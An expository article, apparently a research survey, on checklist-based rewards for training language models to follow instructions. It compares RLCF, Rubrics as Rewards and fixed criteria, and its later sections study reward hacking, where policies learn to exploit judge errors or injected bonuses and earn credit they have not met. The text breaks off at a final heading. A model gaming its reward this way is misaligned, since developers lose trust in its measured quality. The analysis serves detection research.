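# Checklist Rewards and General Quality Criteria in Training Language Models to Follow Instructions

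## Checklists, general criteria and reward signals

After a language model has learned to continue text, developers teach it to follow instructions using reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to an instruction, a scoring system gives each one a score, called the reward, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. When an instruction has one right answer, as in arithmetic, a program can compute the reward by comparing the response with that answer. For requests with no single right answer, such as a letter of complaint, developers increasingly compute the reward from a checklist of yes/no questions written for that one instruction. A second language model answers these questions about each response. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, see signs of similar practice in the technical reports on Kimi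 K2, Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, though those reports document it only in part.

A model can learn to pass its checklist and still give the user a poor answer. One remedy is to add general criteria that apply to every response, such as directness or a fitting tone. Which problems these criteria can fix depends on how rewards change a model and how general criteria differ from checklist items.

### Training by reward

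The *policy* is the model being trained, and the *judge*, which some papers call the *verifier*, is the model that scores its responses. Research on checklists mainly uses two training methods.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one preferred and one rejected. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. People choose the preferred response in the paper's outline, whereas checklist training uses the response with the higher score.

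Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works with a whole group of responses to one question. They sampled 64 per question; Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, who brought the method to checklists, sampled 16. If the responses earn rewards r_1 to r_G, response i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

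and the update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Both methods compare only responses to the same instruction, so a question that every sampled response passes contributes nothing to training, however important it is. *RARE* (2026), a paper on criteria that change during training, makes the related point that fixed criteria can stop distinguishing between responses as the policy's output changes.

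### The checklist and its score

A *checklist* is a list of yes/no questions about a response, written for one instruction. Many papers call it a *rubric*. Each question is an *item*, and each item usually has a *weight*, a number that indicates its importance. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, add the condition that a response should count as acceptable if and only if the answer to every item is yes.

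One instruction in Viswanathan and colleagues' data is to make a sentence with "dense". The two items on its checklist are whether the text contains the word "dense" (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent and grammatically correct sentence (weight 75). They also added a question with weight 100, the *universal requirement*, to this and every other checklist. It covers whether the response addresses the request directly, without needless material, and whether its tone matches the context.

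The judge gives each item k a score s_k. In the simplest case this is 1 for yes and 0 for no, though a judge can also give values in between. An *aggregation rule* then turns the separate scores into one reward. The usual rule is the weighted average, with w_k for the weight of item k:

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

Two invented responses to the "dense" instruction illustrate the effect of the universal requirement. The first is a plain sentence about a dense forest, which passes all three items and earns (100 + 75 + 100) / 275 = 1. The second is "This sentence, which I was delighted to write for you, contains the word dense." It contains the word and is grammatical, but a reasonable judge would fail it on directness, so it earns 175 / 275, or about 0.64. Without the universal requirement, both responses would earn 1, and the reward would not favor the first over the second.

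Gunjal and colleagues divide by the sum of the weights so that rewards are comparable between instructions with long and short lists. Under GRPO, as defined above, the divisor does not affect the update, because it cancels when the advantage is computed. When the responses differ on only one item, that item's weight cancels too. Suppose a group of four contains two forest sentences and two delighted ones, which differ only on the universal requirement. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.64 and 0.64, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if the universal requirement had a weight of 5 instead of 100. Weights matter when items favor different responses, for example when the response with better coverage is less direct.

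Checklists can include faults as well as merits. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow for items with negative weights, where the response earns credit if the fault is missing. They also sort items by what the judge has to look for. A *presence item* rewards a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. An *absence item* rewards it for being free of a fault. Items on correctness count as absence items because the judge has to establish that the response contains no error.

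### Scope and breadth

A *general criterion*, such as the universal requirement, is one that the judge applies to every response, whatever the instruction. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a reward made only of general criteria. It used four fixed statements with equal weights: the response is correct, it answers all essential parts of the question, it is concise, and it meets the user's practical needs.

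Criteria differ in both scope and breadth. *Scope* is whether a criterion applies to one instruction or to all of them. *Breadth* is whether it covers a single property that a reader can check by looking or an overall quality that takes judgement. The two vary independently, so there are four combinations. Reading "checklist versus general criteria" as "precise versus vague" confuses scope with breadth.

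| | Narrow: one checkable property | Broad: an overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| One instruction | Does the text contain the word "dense"? | Is this eulogy moving? |
| Every instruction | Is the response free of comments on itself? | Does the response answer directly, in a fitting tone? |

Broad items often appear on checklists written for a single instruction. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, a benchmark for instruction following, split a request for a hotel questionnaire into three questions, including whether the text is a questionnaire at all and whether it is helpful to guests writing reviews. They acknowledge that people find it hard to agree on what "helpful" means there. Some methods for generating checklists require broad items. The prompt in *OpenRubrics* (2025) tells the generating model to write each item as a universal principle and voids any item that mentions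 a name, a number or another detail of the topic, although the list serves a single request. The prompt in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) also produces a list for a single request, but it requires items that are tied to the request and have clear pass/fail boundaries.

*RubricHub* (2026), a large collection of checklists, covers a range of criteria that need different kinds of checking. Programs check format and word count, while a language model has to assess depth of reasoning or tone. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) instead separates hard rules, which a response must follow to be acceptable, from principles, which it meets to a degree. This distinction is about how binding a criterion is, which does not determine how easy it is to check.

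Criteria that apply to every request also vary in breadth. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared principles aimed at single traits, such as a stated desire for power, with the single broad principle "do what's best for humanity". A preference model (a model trained to score responses) built on the broad principle discouraged the unwanted traits almost as well as one built on the targeted principles, but more detailed principles still gave finer control over specific harms. This evidence comes from large models and questions about harmful conduct, so it may not apply to qualities like conciseness.

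The wording of a criterion does not by itself determine whether it is general or specific to one instruction. Another checklist from Viswanathan and colleagues, for a question about dyspraxia in the fire service, includes the item "Is the text concise?", which could also serve as a general criterion. It is on this list because the generating model happened to write it, and the list for "dense" has no such item. Shan and Shao describe a global set of principles as a prior distribution over criteria and a checklist as the result of conditioning on one instruction, with criteria for a whole domain, such as medicine, in between. They discuss separately how fine-grained criteria are, and they note that the field has not settled its terms.

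Gunjal and colleagues' four fixed statements are all broad, while their per-instruction lists contain many narrow items, such as stating a particular dose. The two therefore differ in both scope (fixed or per-instruction) and breadth, and either could explain a difference in results.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. The term implies no intent on the policy's part: training reinforces whatever scored well. Mahmoud and colleagues separate two sources of the gap, and a little notation makes the split plain. Let R be the reward from the training judge, R* the reward that a faultless judge would give on the same checklist, and Q the actual quality of the response, on the same scale. Then

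R − Q = (R − R*) + (R* − Q)

When R exceeds R*, the cause is *judge error*, which means giving credit for an item that the response does not meet. A checking program can make this error as easily as a judge model. In one example from Viswanathan and colleagues, the user asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting. The program gave full marks to a string that mixed a few Spanish words with fragments of other languages, while the judge model, using the checklist, gave it 0.

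When R* exceeds Q, the problem is an *incomplete checklist*, which omits something that matters and so allows a poor response to meet every item. The delighted sentence about the word "dense" meets both original items in this way. The "if" half of Viswanathan and colleagues' condition then fails, because all the answers are yes but the response is not acceptable.

Neither R* nor Q can be measured directly, so Mahmoud and colleagues approximate them with *reference judges*, three stronger models from different companies that never supply reward during training. When the reference judges apply the same checklist and reject items that the training judge credited, the disagreement suggests that the training judge made an error. When they prefer one response with the checklist and another without it, the checklist is probably leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues do not treat the panel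 as ground truth, since strong models may share the training judge's blind spots.

The two failures are harder to tell apart when an item is vague. Shan and Shao describe policies that satisfy the literal wording of a criterion but miss its intent. Whether that is a judging error or a gap in the list depends on how much one thinks the wording already implied. A broad criterion such as "fully answers the question" leaves out less than a dozen narrow items, but it gives the judge more room for error. Adding broad general criteria to a checklist may therefore fill gaps in the list but introduce new judging errors.

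### History to 2025

General criteria came before checklists. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) presented Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue system trained with 23 fixed rules such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." Human raters tried to make the system break one named rule at a time, then reported whether it had. DeepMind used these reports to train a model that predicts violations, and the reward included both this model's output and a score for which response people preferred. When probed this way, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations. Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) replaced human labels of harm with feedback from a language model guided by a short list of written principles.

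*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) extended model feedback from harm to overall quality. GPT-4 scored about 256,000 responses from 1 to 5 on four fixed, general criteria: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

Researchers first used criteria written for individual instructions to evaluate models. In 2024, Qin and colleagues broke 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions and scored models by the share of yes answers across the whole benchmark, which is the weighted average with equal weights. Human annotators agreed with one another more on these questions than on an overall score from 1 to 5, especially for the harder instructions. According to Viswanathan and colleagues, Cook and colleagues showed the same year that checklists written by a model can help leading proprietary models when they answer, without any training.

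In 2025, researchers began using checklists for training as well as evaluation. Viswanathan and colleagues, who believed they were the first to use such checklists in reinforcement learning, turned the scores into preference pairs for DPO. Gunjal and colleagues used the scores directly as rewards under GRPO.

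## The case for a checklist written for each instruction

Suppose a user asks for a vegan meat substitute that suits someone allergic to soy and gluten, and wants the answer in a single sentence that is both factual and funny. A judge that rates "helpfulness" has to work out that the allergies, the length and the humor all matter before it can grade anything. Viswanathan and colleagues, who use a similar request as the example in their scoring prompt, argue that this makes the judge's task too hard. Reinforcement learning relies on the fact that recognizing a good response should be easier than writing one, and the difference shrinks when the judge must also decide what a good response would contain. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), a model makes that decision in advance by writing a checklist of questions for each instruction, so the judge only has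 to answer them.

### Writing the checklist

For a checklist to pass all acceptable responses and no others, it has to be *comprehensive*, covering most of what matters, and *natural*, requiring only what the instruction implies. Viswanathan and colleagues also want items to be *objective*, so that a program can often check them, and *atomic*, so that each covers one aspect of quality. Objective and atomic items are easier to judge correctly, which matters because, according to earlier work they cite, rewarding bad responses often does more damage in reinforcement learning than failing to reward good ones.

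These properties can conflict. The checklist for the question about dyspraxia in the fire service includes an item on whether the text has a logical flow of information, which makes the list more comprehensive but less objective.

Viswanathan and colleagues compared two ways of generating checklists. In *direct* generation, a language model reads the instruction and lists its requirements. This list may merely repeat the instruction and omit what the user took for granted. *Candidate-based* generation defines a requirement as anything whose absence makes a response fail. Four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters first write responses of varying quality to the instruction. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then reads these responses and writes a checklist of the ways they could fail, giving each item a weight from 0 to 100. For example, if a weak model answers a translation request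 in a jumble of languages, the checklist can cover that failure even though the instruction doesn't mention it.

They then graded both kinds of list, by hand for 50 InFoBench instructions and with GPT-4o for all 500. Candidate-based lists won more often in both evaluations, 56% to 38% by hand and 51% to 41% with GPT-4o. The manual grades differed most on atomicity, at 90 to 68. The two evaluations disagree on comprehensiveness, the property that weak responses were supposed to improve. The manual grades favor candidate-based lists by 82 to 74, while GPT-4o's favor direct lists by 69 to 65, although Viswanathan and colleagues call the trends consistent.

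The training results are a better reason to prefer candidate-based lists. On the strictest measure of IFEval, a benchmark of format constraints that a program can check, the policy scored 72.5 before training, 69.5 after training on direct lists and 72.6 after training on candidate-based ones. Candidate-based lists also did better on FollowBench, which tests requests with a growing number of constraints. On InFoBench, direct lists scored 84.3 and candidate-based lists 84.1, so the gain from training on that benchmark does not depend on showing weak responses to the model that writes the list.

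### From scores to preference pairs

The training data are 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and language models. Viswanathan and colleagues generated a candidate-based checklist for each instruction. They added the universal requirement because, in early runs, the model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself.

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two responses to each instruction. The 72-billion-parameter model then acts as the judge, scoring each response from 0 to 100 on each checklist item. It scores each item 25 times, and RLCF takes the mean to reduce variance.

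Language models are poor at some exact checks, such as counting letters, so RLCF adds a program to check an item where possible. The prompt for writing these programs instructs the model to write code only when the code will check the requirement exactly, and to decline about 95% of the time. A pass counts as 100 and a fail as 0, and RLCF averages this number with the judge's score for the item. The reward is the weighted average over all items.

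RLCF keeps the 40% of pairs in which the two responses differ most on at least one item, labels the response with the higher total as preferred, and trains on these pairs with DPO. Selecting by single items can keep a pair whose totals are close because each response scores higher on a different item. But when Viswanathan and colleagues discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs, selecting by total score worked about as well. Discarding 90% hurt performance badly under either rule. They conclude that the improvement probably comes from the reward rather than the selection method.

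Almost all the time goes to scoring, which took 92 hours, while DPO took about three hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. Reducing the samples per checklist item from 25 to 5 cut scoring to 40 hours. Results on IFEval and InFoBench were comparable, but gains on FollowBench became less consistent, with clear losses on content and situation constraints.

### Results against fixed criteria

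To test whether the checklist was responsible, Viswanathan and colleagues also used the same 72-billion-parameter judge without one. In one baseline, the judge rated each response from 1 to 5 on UltraFeedback's four qualities, and the score was the average of those ratings. In another, it gave a single overall score from 0 to 100, again averaged over 25 samples. Two further baselines, Skywork and ArmoRM, are *reward models*, which are trained specifically to score responses. In every case, the scores determined which response DPO treated as preferred.

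The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The FollowBench column gives the hard satisfaction rate, the percentage of responses that meet every constraint. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more ordinary requests and measure how often a judge model prefers the policy's response to one from a GPT-4 model. The last column corrects for the advantage that longer responses tend to have.

| Source of the scores | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
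|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Checklist with universal requirement | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| UltraFeedback's four qualities | 80.0 | 72.6 (see below) | 52.8 | 33.7 | 38.7 |
| One overall score | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 | 38.1 |

The table's FollowBench average for UltraFeedback may be wrong. The July 2025 version of the paper lists it as 72.6, but the five difficulty levels in that row average 70.1. The scores for levels three to five are identical to those in the row for the overall score, which suggests a copying error. If the error is in the level scores, 72.6 may still be right. The policy started at 71.4, so training on the four fixed qualities helped on FollowBench if the average is 72.6 and hurt if it is 70.1. The checklist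 scores higher in both cases, by 2.7 or 5.2 points.

Checklists have their clearest lead on requests with many explicit constraints. RLCF was the only method that raised the average IFEval score, but the gain was small (77.3 to 78.6), and Viswanathan and colleagues warn that small differences on that benchmark are probably noise. InFoBench may favor checklists somewhat, because it scores responses with the same kind of yes/no questions that RLCF uses for training. Even so, ArmoRM, which uses no checklist, came within 0.6 points of RLCF on InFoBench.

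The case is weaker on ordinary requests. Skywork beat the checklist on AlpacaEval by 44.8 to 36.2 and was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard. The four fixed qualities also beat the checklist on AlpacaEval after correction for length. RLCF's advantage is consistency: it improved the policy on all five benchmarks, while Skywork lowered the policy's scores on FollowBench and IFEval.

The NeurIPS version of the RLCF paper also reports improvements for two other models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct.

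### Why a less accurate score might train better

RewardBench tests whether a scoring method picks the better of two responses, as labeled in advance. Checklists score lower on this test than the reward models they outperform when used for training. Skywork was right on 89.9% of the difficult chat comparisons, and the checklist on 80.7%. Skywork also led by 98.1% to 88.5% on reasoning and by 93.0% to 71.4% on safety. Viswanathan and colleagues say that RLCF is no substitute for safety training. They also cite earlier findings that a reward model's accuracy on such tests poorly predicts how well it trains a policy.

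One of the paper's examples suggests how this could happen. The instruction is to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. One response is a correct translation, and the other is the string of mixed languages described earlier. The judge gave both an overall score of 100, so those scores provide no preference to train on. With the checklist, the same judge gave the translation 95.2 and the gibberish 0.

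The checking program passed both responses, but the correct translation was still preferred. If we leave aside the universal requirement, and assume that the program checked only whether the text is in Spanish and that the judge gave each response the same score on both items, the correct translation earns 97.6 on the Spanish item and 95.2 on the other, an average of 96.4. The gibberish earns 50 and 0, an average of 25.

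Skywork ranked the Spanish pair correctly, giving the translation 25.5 and the gibberish 0. But when the request was for a sentence with "dense", it gave two similar sentences about a forest 33.1 and 8.0, a gap nearly as wide. The checklist judge rated those two almost equally, at 97.3 and 96.6. The baseline kept the pairs with the largest differences in score, so it could train on pairs like this one, where the preference reflects little more than wording. A scoring method can therefore get most clear comparisons right and still add a lot of noise to training.

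Three chosen examples cannot show that this happened across 130,000 instructions. In the third example, about dyspraxia, the single overall score worked well, giving 100 to the sensible response and 0 to the incoherent one.

FollowBench includes *content constraints*, which narrow an open question. One example asks how strong economic data might affect the Federal Reserve's decision on interest rates, and adds that the answer should consider inflation. Viswanathan and colleagues found that RLCF raised hard satisfaction on these constraints from 60.0 to 66.4, while Skywork lowered it to 52.8. They infer that checklists train the policy to attend to the whole instruction.

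The ablations make this harder to interpret. RLCF scored 55.2 on content constraints without the checking programs, and 59.2 with the programs but without the judge. Both are below the untrained policy's 60.0. The programs are meant to check only syntax and format, so it is unclear why removing them should lower the content score by 11 points. On format constraints, where the programs ought to help most, removing them raised the score from 64.0 to 68.7. Some of these differences may be noise, in which case the gain on content is weaker evidence than it appears.

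### The universal requirement as a confound

Every checklist in RLCF includes the universal requirement, so the results do not isolate the effect of the items written for each instruction. Under the scoring prompt, the judge must also consider, for every item, whether the response is direct and its tone fits, as well as whether it meets the specific request. The baseline with one overall score used a nearly identical prompt. The comparison between 84.1 and 76.1 on InFoBench is therefore between a checklist plus general criteria and general criteria alone.

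This is good evidence that a checklist adds something to general criteria. It does not show what a checklist would achieve alone, or how much the universal requirement contributed. Finding out would take another run with the same checklists, no universal requirement, and a scoring prompt that does not mention directness or tone. Viswanathan and colleagues saw overviews before they added the requirement, but they give no scores for those early runs.

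The universal requirement has a fixed weight, so its share of the reward also varies from one instruction to the next. On the Spanish checklist, whose two other items have a combined weight of 200, it makes up a third of the total. On the dyspraxia checklist it makes up 100 of 520, or 19%. But that checklist also has two items on concision and irrelevant information, each with a weight of 75. With these included, 48% of a reward that appears specific to the question is for qualities that would suit almost any response.

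Other differences between RLCF and the baselines probably matter less. RLCF averages more scores, with 25 for each checklist item against the overall judge's 25 in total, but results on InFoBench were still comparable in runs with five samples per item, where a five-item list uses only 25 scores. The UltraFeedback baseline is harder to compare because its judge used a scale from 1 to 5, which distinguishes less finely between responses than an average of 25 scores out of 100.

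### Checklists without a universal requirement

*Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues, comes closer to testing checklists by themselves, because it does not add the same item to every list. It covers medicine and science, where many questions have a correct answer that a program cannot easily recognize. Gunjal and colleagues treat the usual reward for mathematics as a special case of their method, in which the checklist's only item is whether the response matches the known answer. Checklists can be useful even when such an answer exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes work that uses them to penalize spurious reasoning steps in mathematics, which a reward based only on the final answer would not penalize.

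Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 questions in each field. A language model read each question with a reference answer and wrote a checklist, averaging 7.5 items. One question was how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, to avoid overcorrection. The checklist includes both the formula and the smaller dose. With only a general criterion such as "contains correct information", the judge would have to rely on its own knowledge of the dose, and it might well pass a response that confidently recommended 780.

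The main comparison is with *Likert scoring*, in which a judge rates the whole response from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, the best checklist method improved on Likert scoring by up to 31% in relative terms. In the first version of the paper, the improvement was up to 28%, measured on a 1,000-question subset.

A smaller experiment, with training prompts taken from HealthBench itself, helps to separate the effect of the checklist from that of the reference answer:

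| What the judge had besides the question and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (Likert scoring) | 23.9 |
| A reference answer (Likert scoring) | 31.7 |
| A checklist written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A checklist written by people | 34.8 |
| A checklist written with a reference answer | 35.9 |

A checklist written from the question alone raised the score by 8.1 points, about as much as giving the judge a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest checklist method significantly outperforms Likert scoring with a reference, but the difference in this table is only 0.3 points. The stronger result is that a checklist written with the reference did better than either the question-only checklist or the reference alone.

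The model that writes the checklist does not need to be especially capable. The policy scored 31.9 with checklists that Qwen-7B-Instruct wrote without reference answers, and 34.2 with checklists from GPT-4o. Even the weaker checklists did far better than Likert scoring without a reference. Checklists are therefore less likely to work only by passing on a stronger model's medical knowledge, although the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was a separate model and may have added some medical knowledge of its own.

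Gunjal and colleagues also found that their four fixed general statements did worse than checklists written for each question. They explain that generic criteria miss what a particular question requires and the mistakes that responses to it commonly make. Their best-performing method also scored responses differently. The judge read the whole checklist and then gave one rating from 1 to 10, whereas with the fixed statements it checked each one separately and a formula averaged the results.

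That single rating makes it harder to test checklists alone. The judge is prompted to rate the response's overall quality based on how well it satisfies the list, so it could mark down a rambling or badly pitched answer even if no item mentioned those faults. All the checklist scores in the table above come from this method. Some lists may also contain general items, because the prompt for generating them suggests an item on concision wherever brevity is valuable. General criteria therefore still play a part, though a smaller and less regular one than in RLCF.

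HealthBench and InFoBench both score responses against lists of criteria, which may favor a policy trained on such lists. Gunjal and colleagues partly address this concern by also testing on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions that uses no checklist. The best method outperformed Likert scoring there by up to 7% in relative terms, a much smaller gain than on HealthBench.

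How much a checklist helps also depends on the judge. When Qwen-7B-Instruct was the judge during training, the trained policy scored 26.7 with checklists and 22.0 with Likert scoring. With GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 27.9 and 25.3. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that specific questions help a small judge most because they break a difficult evaluation into simpler ones. The pattern is uneven, however, since the checklist's advantage was only 0.1 points with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge.

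## Items credited although the response does not meet them

Judge error is credit for an item that the response does not meet. A judge can also wrongly refuse credit for an item that the response meets, but only judge error lets a policy gain reward it has not earned. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that fixed rules for checking mathematics often reject correct answers, while judge models tend to credit wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, finds that judges applying checklists also err mostly by accepting items they should reject.

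### How training amplifies an error

Suppose a checklist has four items of equal weight, and the policy writes 16 responses that all meet the same two items. An accurate judge scores every response 0.5, so every advantage is zero and GRPO has no signal to train on. Suppose instead that the judge wrongly credits a third item in two of the responses. Those two score 0.75 and receive an advantage of +2.65, against −0.38 for the other 14. The update makes the two responses more likely, although they meet no more items than the others.

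The effect on training depends on why the judge erred. Random errors favor different wording each time, so their effects largely cancel over many instructions. But the wrongly credited responses may share a feature that leads the judge to credit them, such as naming an item's topic without saying what the item requires. Training then makes that feature more common, which gives the judge more chances to repeat the error. If the judge over-credited all 16 responses to an instruction equally, the error would do no harm, since GRPO only compares them with one another.

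In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this process by building errors into the reward. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as certain words or a particular layout, and trained Qwen3-4B with four such features on two datasets. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the score without the bonus leveled off or fell.

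Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, depending on how compatible the feature was with good answers. In the run where it began at step 68, good and poor early responses were about equally likely to have the feature. In the run where it began at step 478, the odds of having it were about half as high for good responses as for poor ones. Six runs are few, but the pattern suggests that a policy finds errors sooner when it can exploit them without making its answers worse. In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of the start of exploitation.

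### Measuring errors during training

With a real judge, nobody knows in advance which features attract wrong credit, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared the training judge with stronger ones as training went on. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 science prompts, using checklists from RubricHub. In each field they used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, for one run and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, for another, and kept the other settings the same. The reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same checklists with the same grading prompt.

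The exploitation rate measures how much of the credit that a policy has just gained is wrong. Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts in its field. An item is *newly credited* if the training judge credits it at one checkpoint but did not at the checkpoint before. The *exploitation rate* is then

(weight of newly credited items that all three reference judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited items)

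Suppose the training judge newly credits four items with weights of 10, 5, 3 and 2. All three reference judges accept the first item and reject the second and third. Two reject the fourth and one accepts it. The exploitation rate is (5 + 3) / 20, or 40%. If two rejections were enough, it would be 50%.

Mahmoud and colleagues call the rate a lower bound because it leaves out such split decisions. It is a lower bound only if the reference judges are right when they agree. The rate also includes some noise, since an item can be newly credited because the policy happened to phrase its answer differently. How the rate changes over training and how it differs between judges are therefore more informative than its level.

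### What the weak and strong judges rewarded

The middle columns of this table show each judge's errors on the untrained policy's responses, as a percentage of all items. An error is a verdict that differs from the majority verdict of the reference judges.

| Field and judge | Wrongly credited | Wrongly refused | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 10.3% | 6.8% | rose from 39% to 65% |
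| Medicine, strong | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak | 19.8% | 4.4% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The 10.3% error rate is a share of all items. The untrained policy met only a minority of them, so wrong credits made up a much larger share of the credit it received.

Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it, but the reward from the reference judges did not. In medicine, the reference reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Under the strong judge, the two rewards rose together.

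HealthBench, which neither the training judges nor the reference judges graded, shows a similar split. The score of the policy trained with the weak medical judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing 25% of the gain, although the scores they list give 19%. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. Even after the decline, the policy trained with the weak judge kept most of its gain.

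Each of these settings had only one training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance. That is less likely for the weak medical judge, because the result was similar with larger policies. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies scored higher with the reference judges, but their newly gained credit was no more reliable.

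The reference judges are themselves language models, so Mahmoud and colleagues also compared all the judges with medical and science experts, on about 3,200 verdicts per field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and reaches 100 when agreement is perfect. The reference judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong judge agreed with the experts about as well, scoring 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while the weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5. The strong judge is therefore not necessarily wrong when it credits an item that the reference judges reject, and some of the remaining 15–28% may be disagreement over borderline items. The experts graded responses from GPT-4 models, not from the trained policies, so they did not directly check the credits that the exploitation rate counts as wrong.

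### Three kinds of wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from the four runs in which the training judge credited an item that the response did not meet. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence on why the training judge had erred. Grouping these sentences produced three types of error, which the table illustrates with invented answers to a question about traveling with insulin.

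| Type of error | Share | Checklist item | What the response says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound item is enough | 36.0% | States that unopened insulin belongs in a refrigerator and must not freeze | "Keep unopened insulin in the refrigerator." |
| Implied content counts as stated | 34.6% | States that insulin should go in hand luggage | "You may need your insulin during the flight." |
| The match is at the wrong level of detail | 29.4% | States that an opened pen keeps for up to 28 days | "Insulin does not keep forever once you open it." |

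In most errors on compound items, as in the table's example, the response meets one condition and ignores another. In the rest, the response gives a list with fewer entries than the item requires. Under the grading prompt, judges were to credit an item only if the response met every part of it, yet errors on compound items were still the most common type. The atomic items that Viswanathan and colleagues recommend would make these errors less likely.

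Atomic items would help less with the other two types of error. In about half of the errors over implied content, the response leaves out a reason or qualification. For example, it gives the right advice but not the explanation that the item asks for. In others, the judge infers a claim that the response never makes. Some of these credits may be harmless, because the user could draw the same inference. The error in level of detail in the insulin example is more clearly harmful, because the user does not learn when to throw the pen away.

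The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both. The mix also barely changed between medicine and science or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors reflect general limits on how well language models check such items. Part of the similarity may have a simpler explanation, since all four runs used checklists from the same collection and GPT-5.4 was instructed to leave the subject matter out of its descriptions. Because the mix is stable, a developer who inspects the errors early in training should see the kinds that will later become more common.

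### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Measuring the exploitation rate takes three expensive judges at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper measure, the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy and the checklists. At each checkpoint, the policy sees the checklist along with the prompt and writes ten responses. The measure compares how probable those responses are for the policy with and without the checklist in view:

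Δ = average of [log p(response | prompt) − log p(response | prompt and checklist)]

The log-probabilities are averaged over tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. Suppose the policy gives the tokens a typical probability of 0.5 with the checklist and 0.3 without it. Then Δ = ln 0.3 − ln 0.5, or about −0.51. If training raises the second probability to 0.4, Δ rises to about −0.22. A value nearer zero means that the policy's responses without the checklist have become more like its responses with it.

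Responses written with the checklist in view are a useful target because the policy can already meet many items when it sees them. The reference judges gave the untrained policy 0.75 with the medical checklist in view and 0.25 without it. Throughout training under the weak judge, the score with the checklist stayed between 0.75 and 0.83, so Δ did not approach zero merely because the target got worse.

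Across the four runs, Δ and the reference judges' reward had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97. Two measures that both rise early in training tend to correlate, so the timing of their peaks is a stricter test. In every run, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the reference reward. Under the weak judges, Δ leveled off or reversed midway through training, while the training reward showed no sign that training should stop.

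Response length does not seem to explain this. Responses grew most under the weak judges, to 4.1 times their original length in medicine, but those were the runs where Δ stopped improving.

Stopping training at the right time improves the reference reward only modestly. In the weak-judge medical runs with three sizes of policy, choosing the checkpoint by training reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points of reference reward on a 100-point scale, while choosing it by Δ lost at most 0.13. Δ also cannot detect an incomplete checklist, because its target is whatever the policy writes to satisfy that same checklist.

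### Using a better judge

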